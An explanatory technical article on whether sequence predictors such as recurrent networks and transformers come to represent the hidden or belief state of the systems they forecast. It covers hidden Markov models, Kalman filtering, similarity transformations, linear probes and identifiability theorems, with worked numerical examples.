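# Do sequence predictors learn the hidden state of the system they predict? Evidence and tests

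## What does it mean for hidden units to match a hidden state?

A sequence predictor is a model that learns to forecast a system's next observation from earlier ones. Language models, which predict pieces of text, are the most familiar kind, but the same training works for planet positions, board game moves or aircraft instrument readings. A system's future usually depends on variables that do not appear in the data, and these make up its hidden state, or latent state. For example, a planet's next position depends on its velocity and on the masses around it, and a single recorded position reveals neither. The predictor is never shown these variables during training, but the numbers inside it may still come to track them.

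Whether hidden units match the hidden state affects how far people can trust a predictor outside its training data. Ptolemy's astronomy forecast the view from Earth accurately, but it implied that the Moon came twice as close at some times as at others, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues recall in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). Using it to calculate the Moon's apparent size would have given badly wrong answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues describe a neural network that forecast simulated orbits accurately. When they trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces, its output implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The match also affects whether people can interpret a network's internals. If those internals hold an estimate of the system's state in a known form, an engineer can extract the estimate,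 compare it with the facts and notice when it drifts. Otherwise, the engineer can inspect little except the forecasts.

### The system and the predictor

The simplest systems with a hidden state have only a few possible states. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, use an example by Jason Eisner in which a climatologist has no weather records for one Baltimore summer, only a man's diary of how many ice creams he ate each day. The hidden state is the weather, which is either hot or cold. A hot day follows a hot day with probability 0.6, and a cold day follows a cold day with probability 0.5. The man eats one, two or three ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on hot days, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on cold days. Tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, and the number of ice creams depends only on that day's weather. These two properties make the system a hidden Markov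 model. An entry of "two" gives no evidence about that day's weather, because it is equally likely on hot and cold days.

Physical systems more often have continuous states. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, work with the standard linear form:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the hidden state, u is a known control input, and y is the measurement. A, B and C are fixed matrices, w is random noise in the motion, and v is random noise in the instruments. In one of the simulated systems, the state has four variables and the measurement has three.

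A neural network turns past observations into a forecast through layers of hidden units, each of which takes a numerical value on each input. Those values, listed as one vector, are the network's activations. (Engineers often call them "hidden states" as well, an unlucky clash of terms, since they belong to the network and the hidden state belongs to the system.)

The two dominant designs store the past differently. The Stanford lecture slides *RNNs and LSTMs* define a recurrent network as one in which the value of some unit depends on that unit's own earlier outputs. At each step, the network combines its previous activations with the new observation to produce a new vector of activations. Everything it retains about the distant past has to fit into that fixed-size vector. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a record for every past input and can use any of them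 when it computes a forecast.

This difference changes what good forecasts imply about a network's hidden units. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) say that a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must hold in its activations everything about the past that helps to predict the future. They find this implication "much less obvious" for transformers. Teoh and colleagues argue that nothing built into a transformer favors compressing its history into a summary, because it can always return to the original inputs. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case, in which a model that can forecast from the full history could do so perfectly even if its internal summary were a constant that carried no information.

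### Three things the activations could match

A researcher has to choose whether to compare activations with the true state, the belief state, or the next-observation probabilities. The true state is what is actually the case, such as the weather that day or the position and speed of the aircraft. The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the observations so far. ("Belief" is a term from probability theory here and doesn't imply a mind.) The next-observation probabilities are the only one of the three that the training objective scores directly.

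A small example shows how the three differ. A system has two states, A and B. State A emits the letter "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and state B emits them with the probabilities reversed. At each step, the system emits a letter, then stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other with probability 0.1.

State A produces the letter "a" with probability 0.8, and state B produces it with probability 0.2. If the two states are equally likely at first, seeing an "a" raises the probability of A to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The system then switches states with probability 0.1. It could have stayed in A or moved there from B, so the probability of A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next letter is therefore "a" with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If a second "a" arrives, the probability of A rises to 0.592 /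 0.644, or about 0.92, then falls to about 0.835 after the possible switch.

| Letters so far | Probability that A emitted the last letter | Probability that A will emit the next letter | Probability that the next letter is "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.644 |
| a, a | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| a, b | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| b, a | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.540 |
| an endless run of a | 0.964 | 0.872 | 0.723 |

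The rows for "a, b" and "b, a" contain the same letters but give different beliefs, because recent letters are stronger evidence about the current state. A network that only counted letters could not tell the two sequences apart.

Shai and colleagues write the update as one formula. Let η be the current belief as a row of probabilities, and let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the system, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The new belief is η T(x), divided by the sum of its entries. For the letter "a" above, the table has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the belief (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26). The sum is the probability of the letter that has just arrived, given the old belief. It is 0.5 for the first "a" and 0.644 for the second.

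The example has two columns of beliefs, and a test must specify which one it uses. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) distinguishes the belief about a state before its symbol arrives from the belief afterwards. It takes the earlier belief as the main target because a network predicting a symbol has not yet received it. In the two-state system, the choice makes no difference to a linear comparison, because each column is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant.

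### Why the true state is usually out of reach

The last row of the table shows that even an endless run of "a", the strongest evidence for A that this system can produce, leaves a chance of about 3.6 per cent that B emitted the latest letter. More computation would not reduce that chance, and neither would better knowledge of the system's rules, since the calculation already uses the exact rules. Shai and colleagues point out that a predictor must first learn how the system works and then infer from a finite record which state it is in now. Noise limits that inference however well the predictor has learned the system.

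The true state and the belief state coincide in a board game such as Othello, because the moves so far fix the position completely and the belief state puts all its probability on one board. With noisy observations they generally differ, and the belief state then contains all the information about the true state that any predictor could have. It is also enough for predicting the future. Teoh and colleagues define a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the entire future as well as the full history does. The distribution in the table meets this definition, but so do other summaries, including the full history itself.

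For continuous systems the filter estimate plays the same part. It is the best running estimate of the hidden state from past observations, and for a linear system with Gaussian noise the Kalman filter computes it. Write x̂ for the estimate. At each step the filter moves x̂ forward by the known dynamics and then corrects it by the forecast error:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + F (y(t) − C x̂(t))

The Kalman gain matrix F sets how much an unexpected measurement changes the estimate x̂. New noise enters at every step, so x̂ never converges to the true state x. Sattar and colleagues therefore compare their network's activations with x̂ rather than x.

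### Why next-observation probabilities are not enough

A belief state can also contain more information than the next forecast requires. The two-state system cannot show this because its probability of "a" is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of A. Each probability determines the other, so activations that match the belief match the forecast equally well.

Shai and colleagues describe a system in which an observer can hold very different beliefs about the hidden state and still make the same forecast of the next digit. The system emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts with no idea of the position in the cycle gives 0 and 1 even odds. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer knows that the random digit is next, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. The odds are even again, but the observer now also knows that the digit after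 next will be a 0. A network whose activations reflected only the forecast of the next digit would represent both situations the same way, and would have to recover the difference from somewhere else one step later.

Similarly, in the linear system with four state variables and three measurements, a forecast of the next measurement consists of three numbers, which cannot in general determine a four-dimensional estimate. Showing convincingly that a network holds the belief state or filter estimate therefore requires a system where these contain more information than the next-step forecast.

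### How close a match has to be

Even after we settle on a target, activations can match it more or less closely. Claims in this field vary in how close a match they assert, with at least three levels of strength.

The strictest kind of match is one hidden unit per state variable. For a pendulum, one unit would follow the angle and another the speed, each perhaps on a different scale. Training on forecasts gives little reason to expect this, because later layers can work just as well from mixtures of the variables. The obstacle is firmer for linear systems, where an invertible change of coordinates, called a similarity transformation, changes the state variables without changing any observation.

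A more reasonable requirement is that the activations within some subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of all their possible values, are an invertible linear function of the state. For example, one direction might hold the angle plus the speed and another the angle minus the speed. No unit corresponds to either variable, but a fixed matrix recovers the angle and speed from the pair, and equal steps in the state produce equal steps in the activations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports a match of this kind for systems made of several independent parts, with the belief about each part in its own subspace at right angles to the others.

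The weakest claim is that the state is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activations. The usual procedure is a linear readout, also called a linear probe. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on sequences from a simulator that logs the true state, and fits a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, to each state variable. The target can also be the belief state or filter estimate.

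The score is normally R², the share of the target's variance that the fitted map explains. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the target's variance. A perfect map scores 1, a map that always returns the target's average scores 0, and a bad map can score below 0 on data it wasn't fitted to.

An R² score is hard to interpret without knowing the target. If a network's activations hold the belief exactly after one letter from the earlier two-state system, the readout scores 1 against the belief. It scores only 0.36 against the true state that emitted the letter, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, because the state has a variance of 0.25 and the best possible guess leaves a mean squared error of 0.16. Someone who saw only the lower score could mistake noise in the system for a fault in the network.

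The match also depends on the direction in which it is measured. Forward R² measures how well a linear map from the activations recovers the state, and reverse R² measures how much of the activations' variance a linear map from the state explains. For example, if one unit has the value s + g and another has the value g, where s is the state and g is an unrelated quantity with nine times its variance, subtracting the second unit from the first recovers s exactly, so forward R² is 1. But s accounts for only one nineteenth of the two units' total variance, so reverse R² is about 0.05.

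The existence of directions that carry the state cannot distinguish a subspace match from decodability, because any exact linear readout picks out such directions. In that example, it picks out the difference between the two units. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses variance to distinguish the two claims. Its stricter definition requires the activations to equal a linear image of the state plus a constant and a remainder that is small compared with the part the state explains. A high forward R² alone does not meet this definition, and even untrained networks can have a high forward R².

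## How much of a linear system's state do observations determine?

Observations of a linear system determine its hidden state at best up to an invertible change of coordinates. More data, a larger network or longer training can't remove this limit, because it comes from the algebra of the linear state-space model, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) with y(t) = C x(t) + v(t). Here x is the hidden state, a list of n numbers, u is the input and y is the observation. The disturbances w and instrument errors v have covariance matrices Σw and Σv.

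### Different states, identical observations

Take any invertible n × n matrix S and define a new state x̃(t) = S x(t), so that x(t) = S⁻¹ x̃(t). Multiplying the first equation by S and substituting for x gives:

x̃(t+1) = S x(t+1)

= S A x(t) + S B u(t) + S w(t)

= (S A S⁻¹) x̃(t) + (S B) u(t) + S w(t)

The second equation becomes:

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t) = (C S⁻¹) x̃(t) + v(t)

These equations have the same form as the originals, with SAS⁻¹ in place of A, SB in place of B and CS⁻¹ in place of C. The disturbance Sw has covariance SΣwSᵀ, and the instrument noise is unchanged. Every y(t) is also unchanged, because CS⁻¹x̃ equals Cx. S is a similarity transformation. Sattar and colleagues call the two descriptions equally valid representations of the same behavior.

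Comparing activations with the filter estimate instead of the true state has the same problem, because the same substitution turns the estimate x̂ into Sx̂ and the Kalman gain F into SF but leaves every forecast error unchanged.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, insisted for this reason that the state vector is abstract, whereas inputs and outputs have physical meaning. An engineer might describe a moving cart by its position and velocity. If the cart is coasting, its position now and its position one second from now would serve equally well. The engineer prefers velocity because of what they know about physics, and a record of positions gives no reason to prefer it.

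### Parts of the state that never show

Some parts of a state may have no effect on the observations. Without noise or inputs, the first observations are y(0) = C x(0), y(1) = C A x(0), y(2) = C A² x(0) and so on. If the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, these equations have exactly one solution for x(0), and the system is observable. Further rows would not increase the rank, because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are linear combinations of I, A, …, Aⁿ⁻¹.

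For the coasting cart, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). An instrument that measures position has C = (1, 0), so the stack has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its rank is 2, so two position readings determine the velocity. A speedometer has C = (0, 1), and both rows of the stack are (0, 1). The rank is 1, so no number of speedometer readings can determine where the cart is.

Controllability is the corresponding property for inputs. A system is controllable if the matrices B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, form a matrix of rank n. Inputs can then steer the system from any state to any other. If a system starts at rest, any part of the state that inputs cannot move stays at zero and contributes nothing to the output.

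Kalman showed that every linear system splits into four parts, according to whether inputs can move each part (controllable) and whether outputs depend on it (observable). The response to inputs depends only on the part that is both. One of his examples is a circuit whose two state variables are the magnetic flux in an inductor and the charge on a capacitor. When the component sizes match, the applied voltage moves only the sum of the two variables, and the current depends only on their difference. If the circuit starts at rest, the difference stays at zero and the current always equals the voltage, as in a one-ohm resistor. Measurements of voltage and current then give no information about the two state variables.

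A model is minimal if no model with fewer state variables has the same response. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) gives the two classical results. A model is minimal exactly when it is controllable and observable, and any two minimal models with the same response are related by a unique similarity transformation.

This follows from how the state links past inputs to future outputs. If a system at rest receives a brief pulse, its outputs at the following steps are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. The Hankel matrix arranges these outputs with CB, CAB, CA²B, … in the first row, CAB, CA²B, CA³B, … in the second, and so on. It equals the stack C, CA, CA², … multiplied by the row B, AB, A²B, …. Two minimal models with the same response therefore factor the same Hankel matrix, each through the n numbers in its state. Two such factorizations can differ only by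 an invertible matrix and its inverse inserted between the factors, and that matrix is S.

The rank of the table is the dimension of the minimal state, so the response alone determines how many state variables the system needs. In 1966, B. L. Ho and Kalman published an algorithm that builds a minimal model from the table. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman credits Ho with the algorithm and says that Youla and Tissi, and separately Silverman, found the basic results at almost the same time.

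De Schutter points out that noise in real measurements generally gives the table full rank, so the dimension depends partly on an analyst's judgment of which singular values (the strengths of the table's independent components) are large enough to count.

### A hidden rotation in two sets of coordinates

*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) studies a point that moves around a circle by a fixed angle at each step while an observer sees only its first coordinate. If we leave out noise and use an angle of 0.4 radians, the transition matrix A has rows (0.921, −0.389) and (0.389, 0.921), where 0.921 is the cosine of the angle and 0.389 is its sine. The observation matrix C is (1, 0).

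One observation does not determine the next. The points (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both produce the observation 0.6, but the next observation is 0.241 from the first point and 0.864 from the second. Two successive observations are enough to determine the point. For a point z = (z₁, z₂), the current observation is z₁ and the next is 0.921 z₁ − 0.389 z₂. The matrix S that maps the point to this pair has rows C = (1, 0) and CA = (0.921, −0.389), so it is the stack from the observability test. Its determinant is −0.389, so S is invertible. If the rotation angle were zero or half a turn, the determinant would be zero and the second coordinate would never affect the observations.

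The pair is thus an equally good state, with its own transition matrix, SAS⁻¹. The pair's first entry at the next step is its present second entry, so the matrix's first row is (0, 1). The second row is (−1, 1.842) because, for a rotation by a fixed angle, a trigonometric identity makes each observation equal to twice the cosine of that angle times the previous observation, minus the one before that. SAS⁻¹ looks unrelated to A, but the two matrices have the same eigenvalues, which govern the system's behavior over time.

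| Property | Position on the circle | Pair of successive observations |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the transition matrix | (0.921, −0.389) and (0.389, 0.921) | (0, 1) and (−1, 1.842) |
| Trace | 1.842 | 1.842 |
| Determinant | 1 | 1 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.921 ± 0.389i | 0.921 ± 0.389i |
| Length of the state vector during a turn | always 1 | between 0.28 and 1.39 |
| Angle between the states that start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° | 133° |

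The eigenvalues have size 1 and angle 0.4, so both matrices describe a motion that neither grows nor decays and advances by 0.4 radians at each step. A and SAS⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues for every S because they have the same characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the eigenvalues. The response to inputs is also unchanged, because each S in (CS⁻¹)(SAS⁻¹)ᵏ(SB) cancels with a neighboring S⁻¹ to leave CAᵏB. The minimal state dimension, observability and controllability don't change either.

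Changing coordinates can change lengths and angles. In the second set of coordinates, the circle becomes an ellipse about five times as long as it is wide. Two states that were far apart can end up close together, and a variable that had its own axis can end up spread over all of them. Observations therefore can't determine which hidden unit holds which variable, or whether two variables lie at right angles. Analysts can choose axes by convention, such as the balanced coordinates De Schutter describes, in which each state variable is as controllable as it is observable. But there is no reason to expect a network to use the same axes unless something in its design or training favors them.

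A linear readout avoids this difficulty because every weighted sum of the old state variables is also a weighted sum of the new ones. Fitting a readout means choosing one sum from the set of all such sums, which is the same in any coordinates. Lindquist and Pavon (1984) build their theory on this set in *On the Structure of State-Space Models for Discrete-Time Stochastic Vector Processes*.

### When only noise drives the system

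The uniqueness theorem concerns responses to known inputs, but many sequence predictors receive only the output of a system driven by noise. Minimal models of such an output can differ in both the choice of S and the noise covariances, as van Schuppen explains in *Stochastic realization problems*.

Take a state with one variable that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and receives a disturbance of variance 1. An instrument measures it with independent noise, also of variance 1. The Kalman filter's forecast errors e(t) then have variance 2.48, and its estimate satisfies:

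x̂(t+1) = 0.9 x̂(t) + 0.54 e(t)

y(t) = x̂(t) + e(t)

These equations also fully describe a different system, whose state is x̂ and whose only noise is e. In both systems, the observations have variance 6.26 and neighboring observations have covariance 4.74, which is multiplied by 0.9 for each further step between them. If the noise is Gaussian, these figures determine the probability of every sequence of observations, so no record of observations can be used to tell which system produced it. No S turns one system into the other, because S never changes the instrument noise, which has variance 1 in one system and 2.48 in the other.

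The variance of the state is 5.26 in the first system and 3.78 in the second. Van Schuppen shows that the possible state covariances form a bounded set with a smallest and a largest member. In this example, with the coefficients 0.9 and 1 held fixed, the variance ranges from 3.78 to 5.94, and the filter estimate has the smallest. The observations determine how the state evolves on average, but not how much of the randomness comes from the state and how much from the instrument. A network trained on them has no evidence favoring x over x̂ as the system's real state, and it could compute only x̂ from past observations.

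Noise also complicates the test for minimality. In another of van Schuppen's examples, the same noise enters both equations. With one choice of his coefficient, the system is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) − 1.5 v(t) and y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v has variance 1. This system passes both rank tests. But the state has variance 3, so the covariance between neighboring observations is 0.5 × 3 − 1.5 = 0, and the covariances at longer gaps are also zero. The output is therefore pure noise of variance 4, and a perfect predictor would need no state. The correct condition for minimality is that the state affects the distribution of future observations and the distribution of past observations depends on the state.

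### Networks wider than the state

A network usually has many more hidden units, m, than the system has state variables, n. When m is larger than n, no invertible matrix can relate the network's activation vector h to the state x. The most that can hold is x = P h, where P is a projection, used here to mean an n × m matrix with independent rows that keeps the state and discards everything else.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the network is linear too and that its activations change by h(t+1) = M h(t) when there is no input or noise. There are two ways to get from the present activations to the next state. One is to project and then step, which gives A P h. The other is to step and then project, which gives P M h. If the projected activations are to behave as the system's state, the two results have to agree:

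P M h = A P h

Similarly, if the system has inputs, P times the network's input matrix must equal B. The network's output must also depend on h only through P h.

As a small example, suppose we store the last three observations of the rotation instead of two. At each step the oldest entry drops out, the other two move along, and the new entry is 1.842 times the latest observation, minus the one before it. M therefore has rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1.842). Let P be the matrix that discards the oldest entry, with rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let A be the transition matrix for pairs, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1.842). Then PM = AP, and both have rows (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1.842).

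The eigenvalues of M are 0.921 ± 0.389i and 0. The first two are the system's, and the zero belongs to the entry that the network discards. In general, when PM = AP, every eigenvalue of A is also an eigenvalue of M, but M can have others. The eigenvalues of a wide network should include the system's, possibly alongside many unrelated to it.

Several projections can fit the same data. On the rotation, the middle of three observations always equals the sum of the outer two divided by 1.842, so a readout could compute it from the outer two and ignore the unit that stores it. This readout would return the right state on every real sequence and satisfy the condition there. But if an experimenter changed the middle unit directly, it would disagree with a readout that uses that unit. Agreement on real sequences is therefore weaker evidence than equality of the matrices PM and AP, which also covers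 activations the network never reaches by itself.

The surplus dimensions correspond to the unobservable and uncontrollable parts that Kalman's theorem separates out. The oldest of the three entries is unobservable because the forecast does not depend on it. Two units that always hold the same value add an uncontrollable dimension because no input moves their difference away from zero. For a linear network, standard algorithms remove both kinds of surplus, and the remaining model should match the system's minimal model up to an invertible change of coordinates S.

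### The same freedom in hidden Markov models

Kalman noticed that his theorem had a counterpart for machines with finitely many states. Edward Moore had shown that, under a condition like controllability, all machines that no single experiment can tell apart have the same smallest version, except for the names of its states. In a hidden Markov model, the observer's belief is a row of probabilities updated by matrices, so the representation can again change by any invertible matrix S, which allows more than renaming states.

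With η for the starting belief, T(x) for the table that updates it after the letter x, and **1** for a column of ones, the probability of a sequence is:

η T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(xₖ) **1**

Replace η by ηS, every T(x) by S⁻¹T(x)S, and **1** by S⁻¹**1**. Each S meets an S⁻¹ and cancels, so every sequence keeps its probability. (S stands on the right here because beliefs are rows.)

In the earlier system with states A and B, the table for "a" has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Let S have rows (1.125, −0.125) and (−0.125, 1.125). The new table has rows (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18), and all its entries are probabilities. It describes a system that switches state before emitting a letter. After a single "a", the belief in A is 0.74 in the old model and 0.8 in the new one. A range of ordinary hidden Markov models between these two give every letter sequence the same probability, so the observations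 alone do not determine the belief.

Most choices of S produce tables that don't belong to an ordinary hidden Markov model. For example, suppose we write a belief as the sum and difference of its two probabilities. The table for "a" then has rows (0.5, 0.24) and (0.3, 0.4), and the table for "b" has rows (0.5, −0.24) and (−0.3, 0.4). The negative entries can't be probabilities, but the formula still works. The starting belief becomes (1, 0), and the column of ones becomes a column with entries 1 and 0. The probability of two "a"s in a row is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.322, the same as in the original model.

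*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) defines a generalized hidden Markov model as a starting vector and one matrix for each symbol, whose entries need not be probabilities. The sum of the matrices must leave some column vector unchanged. This vector replaces the column of ones in an ordinary hidden Markov model, and the starting vector times this column must equal 1. No sequence may have a negative probability. Ordinary hidden Markov models are the special case in which the matrices have no negative entries and the column consists of ones.

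Some processes have a generalized model with a few dimensions, but any ordinary hidden Markov model of them needs infinitely many states. Riechers and colleagues give examples that a single quantum bit could generate and whose generalized models need at most four real dimensions. No belief over finitely many hidden states exists for these processes, but a researcher can still compare a network's activations with the vector that the generalized model updates after each symbol, again only up to an invertible S.

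## What can be determined when the system is nonlinear?

Observations of a nonlinear system determine its hidden state at best up to an arbitrary invertible map, unless the system meets further conditions. Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = f(x(t)) and the instruments record y(t) = g(x(t)). For any invertible function φ, the new state x̃ = φ(x) follows x̃(t+1) = φ(f(φ⁻¹(x̃(t)))) and gives the same observations, since g(φ⁻¹(x̃(t))) = y(t). In a linear system φ has to keep the equations linear, which leaves only the similarity transformations. When f and g can be any functions, φ can bend and stretch the state in any way, as long as it stays invertible.

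A next-observation predictor has no reason to prefer x over φ(x), because its later layers can undo φ.

### Independence is not enough

An extra assumption about the hidden variables might narrow the choice. Independent component analysis assumes they are statistically independent and looks for a map that separates them. This works for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian variables. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen analyzed the nonlinear version in 1999, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) cites them for the conclusion that the problem has no unique answer without additional structure.

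To see why, suppose each observation consists of two continuous numbers. Let the first hidden variable be the first number's percentile, and the second be the second number's percentile among all observations with the same first number. These two variables are independent, and together they determine the observation. If we start with the second number instead, we generally get a different pair of independent variables that explains the data just as well.

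The ambiguity can be severe. Two independent standard Gaussian variables can be the coordinates of a point in the plane. Suppose we rotate each point around the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin, so that points at distance 1 make half a turn and points at distance 2 make a full turn. The original distribution is circularly symmetric and each ring of points only rotates, so the new coordinates are also two independent standard Gaussian variables. Either pair could be the hidden state, yet the best linear readout of one pair from the other explains only about 1 per cent of the variance.

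### What each guarantee allows a tester to conclude

Theorems in this area show which maps between the state x and the activations h remain possible after training. The table lists their guarantees from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Form | What the map preserves | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | h = φ(x) | Which states differ | A flexible nonlinear decoder can recover the state. A poor linear readout is not evidence against a match. |
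| Linear | h = Ax + b | Straight lines | Linear readouts should score near 1 in both directions. Distances and single units have no fixed meaning. |
| Orthogonal | h = Qx | Distances and angles | States that are close in the system are close in the network, with no fitting needed. |
| Reordering and rescaling | each unit is a multiple of one variable | Individual variables | Units match variables one to one, and changing a unit should change one variable. |

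An orthogonal map Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Recovering the hidden state x up to such a map is enough for some practical purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with Qx gives the same actions as planning with x if the planning objective depends only on distances, such as the distance to a goal.

The last guarantee also has a weaker version, in which each unit is an invertible but nonlinear function of one variable. Such a unit can be interpreted on its own, even though a linear readout from it may recover the variable poorly.

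### Recovery up to a rotation

Klindt and colleagues' theorem concerns LeJEPA, a training method for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). An encoder turns each observation into a vector of activations, and training pulls together the vectors of two related observations, such as nearby video frames. LeJEPA predicts these representations, not the observations themselves, and its basic form has no separate predictor. The theorem's guarantees therefore don't carry over to sequence predictors.

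The theorem also needs a restrictive kind of system. The hidden variables are independent, and each evolves without influence from the others. Each is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and moves according to:

x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here x′ is the next value, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ is the correlation between successive values, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all variables. The observation can be a highly nonlinear function of the state, but the encoder must be able to invert it. A single observation therefore determines the whole state, so the true state and the belief state coincide. An aircraft whose speed can't be determined from a single reading would not meet this condition unless the encoder received several readings at once.

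Training minimizes the average squared distance between h(x′) and h(x) while requiring the activations to have a standard Gaussian distribution. This requirement prevents the network from reaching a perfect score by giving every observation the same vector. It also gives each unit variance 1, so the unit's average squared change equals 2 minus twice the correlation between its successive values, and training favors units whose values change little from one step to the next.

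Linear functions of the state persist best. A unit that holds x has correlation ρ with its next value, x′. A unit that holds x² − 1 has a correlation of only ρ², because given x, the expected value of x′² is ρ²x² + 1 − ρ², so the expected value of x′² − 1 is ρ²(x² − 1). Similarly, a unit that holds x³ − 3x has correlation ρ³. These functions are Hermite polynomials, and the Hermite polynomial of degree d has correlation ρᵈ with its next value.

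Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated with one another, both at one time and across a step, and any unit is a weighted sum of them. (With several hidden variables, the sum also includes products of the polynomials.) If degree 1 supplies a share w₁ of the unit's variance, degree 2 a share w₂ and so on, the unit's correlation with its next value is:

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, so the total can't exceed ρ, and it reaches ρ only if w₁ is 1. For example, if ρ is 0.95, a unit that is nine tenths linear and one tenth cubic by variance has correlation 0.941. Every unit at the optimum is therefore linear. Since the units are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, h(x) = Qx, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. Klindt and colleagues checked this and their other proofs with the proof assistant Lean, taking standard background results as axioms.

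### Why the hidden variables have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among systems with independent, stationary variables and additive noise, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee a linear match. With steady noise of strength K, the most persistent function u of a variable with probability density p satisfies, for some positive number λ:

K (u″ + (log p)′ u′) = −λu

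If the most persistent function u is x itself, then u′ is 1 and u″ is 0, so (log p)′ = −λx/K. The logarithm of the density is then a downward parabola, so the density is Gaussian. For other distributions the most persistent function is still monotonic, so a unit can track the variable, but its output is a nonlinear function of it.

Gaussian variables are not sufficient if they influence each other. Take the rotation by 0.4 radians per step from the linear case, multiply the result by 0.95 at each step, and add enough Gaussian noise to keep both variances at 1. The two coordinates are independent at any one time, but each influences the other's next value. A unit that holds one coordinate has correlation 0.95 × 0.921 = 0.875 with its next value. A unit that holds the squared distance from the center has correlation 0.95² = 0.9025, because rotation leaves the distance unchanged. The proof requires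 only that the units be uncorrelated and have variance 1. Under those constraints, a network with two units would use one for the squared distance and lose part of the position. Most mechanical systems have this kind of coupling, since velocity changes position and forces that depend on position change velocity.

The hidden variables must also change at similar speeds, with the fastest changing at most twice as fast as the slowest. Otherwise, the predictor can learn the square of a slow variable in place of a fast one. For example, if the correlation between successive time steps is 0.99 for a slow variable and 0.95 for a fast one, it is 0.98 for the square of the slow variable, so the square is learned instead of the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in their experiments.

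Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and a further theorem bounds the resulting error. Let δ be the loss in excess of what a linear map would reach, and let ε measure how far the activations' covariance matrix is from the identity. Then some orthogonal Q satisfies:

average of ‖h(x) − Qx‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95, ε = 0 and an excess loss of 0.0095, the squared error summed over all units is at most 0.11. With ρ = 0.999, the same excess loss only limits the error to about 27, which is useless for a system with a few variables. The limit is looser because, when successive observations are almost identical, even badly distorted units persist nearly as well as linear ones.

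### How the recovery holds up in tests

In simulations that met the theorem's assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered two hidden variables up to a rotation from four nonlinear mixtures, including the spiral. With 2 to 2,048 hidden variables, forward R² stayed above 0.999, while a linear readout from the raw observations scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Forward R² fell to 0.66 at 4,096 variables, but training on batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256 raised it to 0.9994. In these larger simulations, the encoder's architecture mirrored the simulated mixture, so these tests show that training finds the solution when the network can easily express it.

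A harder test used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The hidden state was the pair of joint angles, and the encoder saw only rendered images. When the researchers drew the angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, with ρ at 0.9 or higher, R² was 0.95 in both directions. They then used angles from recorded movements of an arm that a trained controller was steering toward targets. Real data usually come from purposeful behavior like this. For images eight frames apart, forward R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist, and reverse R² was 0.50. For successive frames, the wrist's R² was −0.03. Only the way the angles varied had changed between the two cases, but the recorded movements broke several assumptions at once, so we can't tell from this test which of them mattered most.

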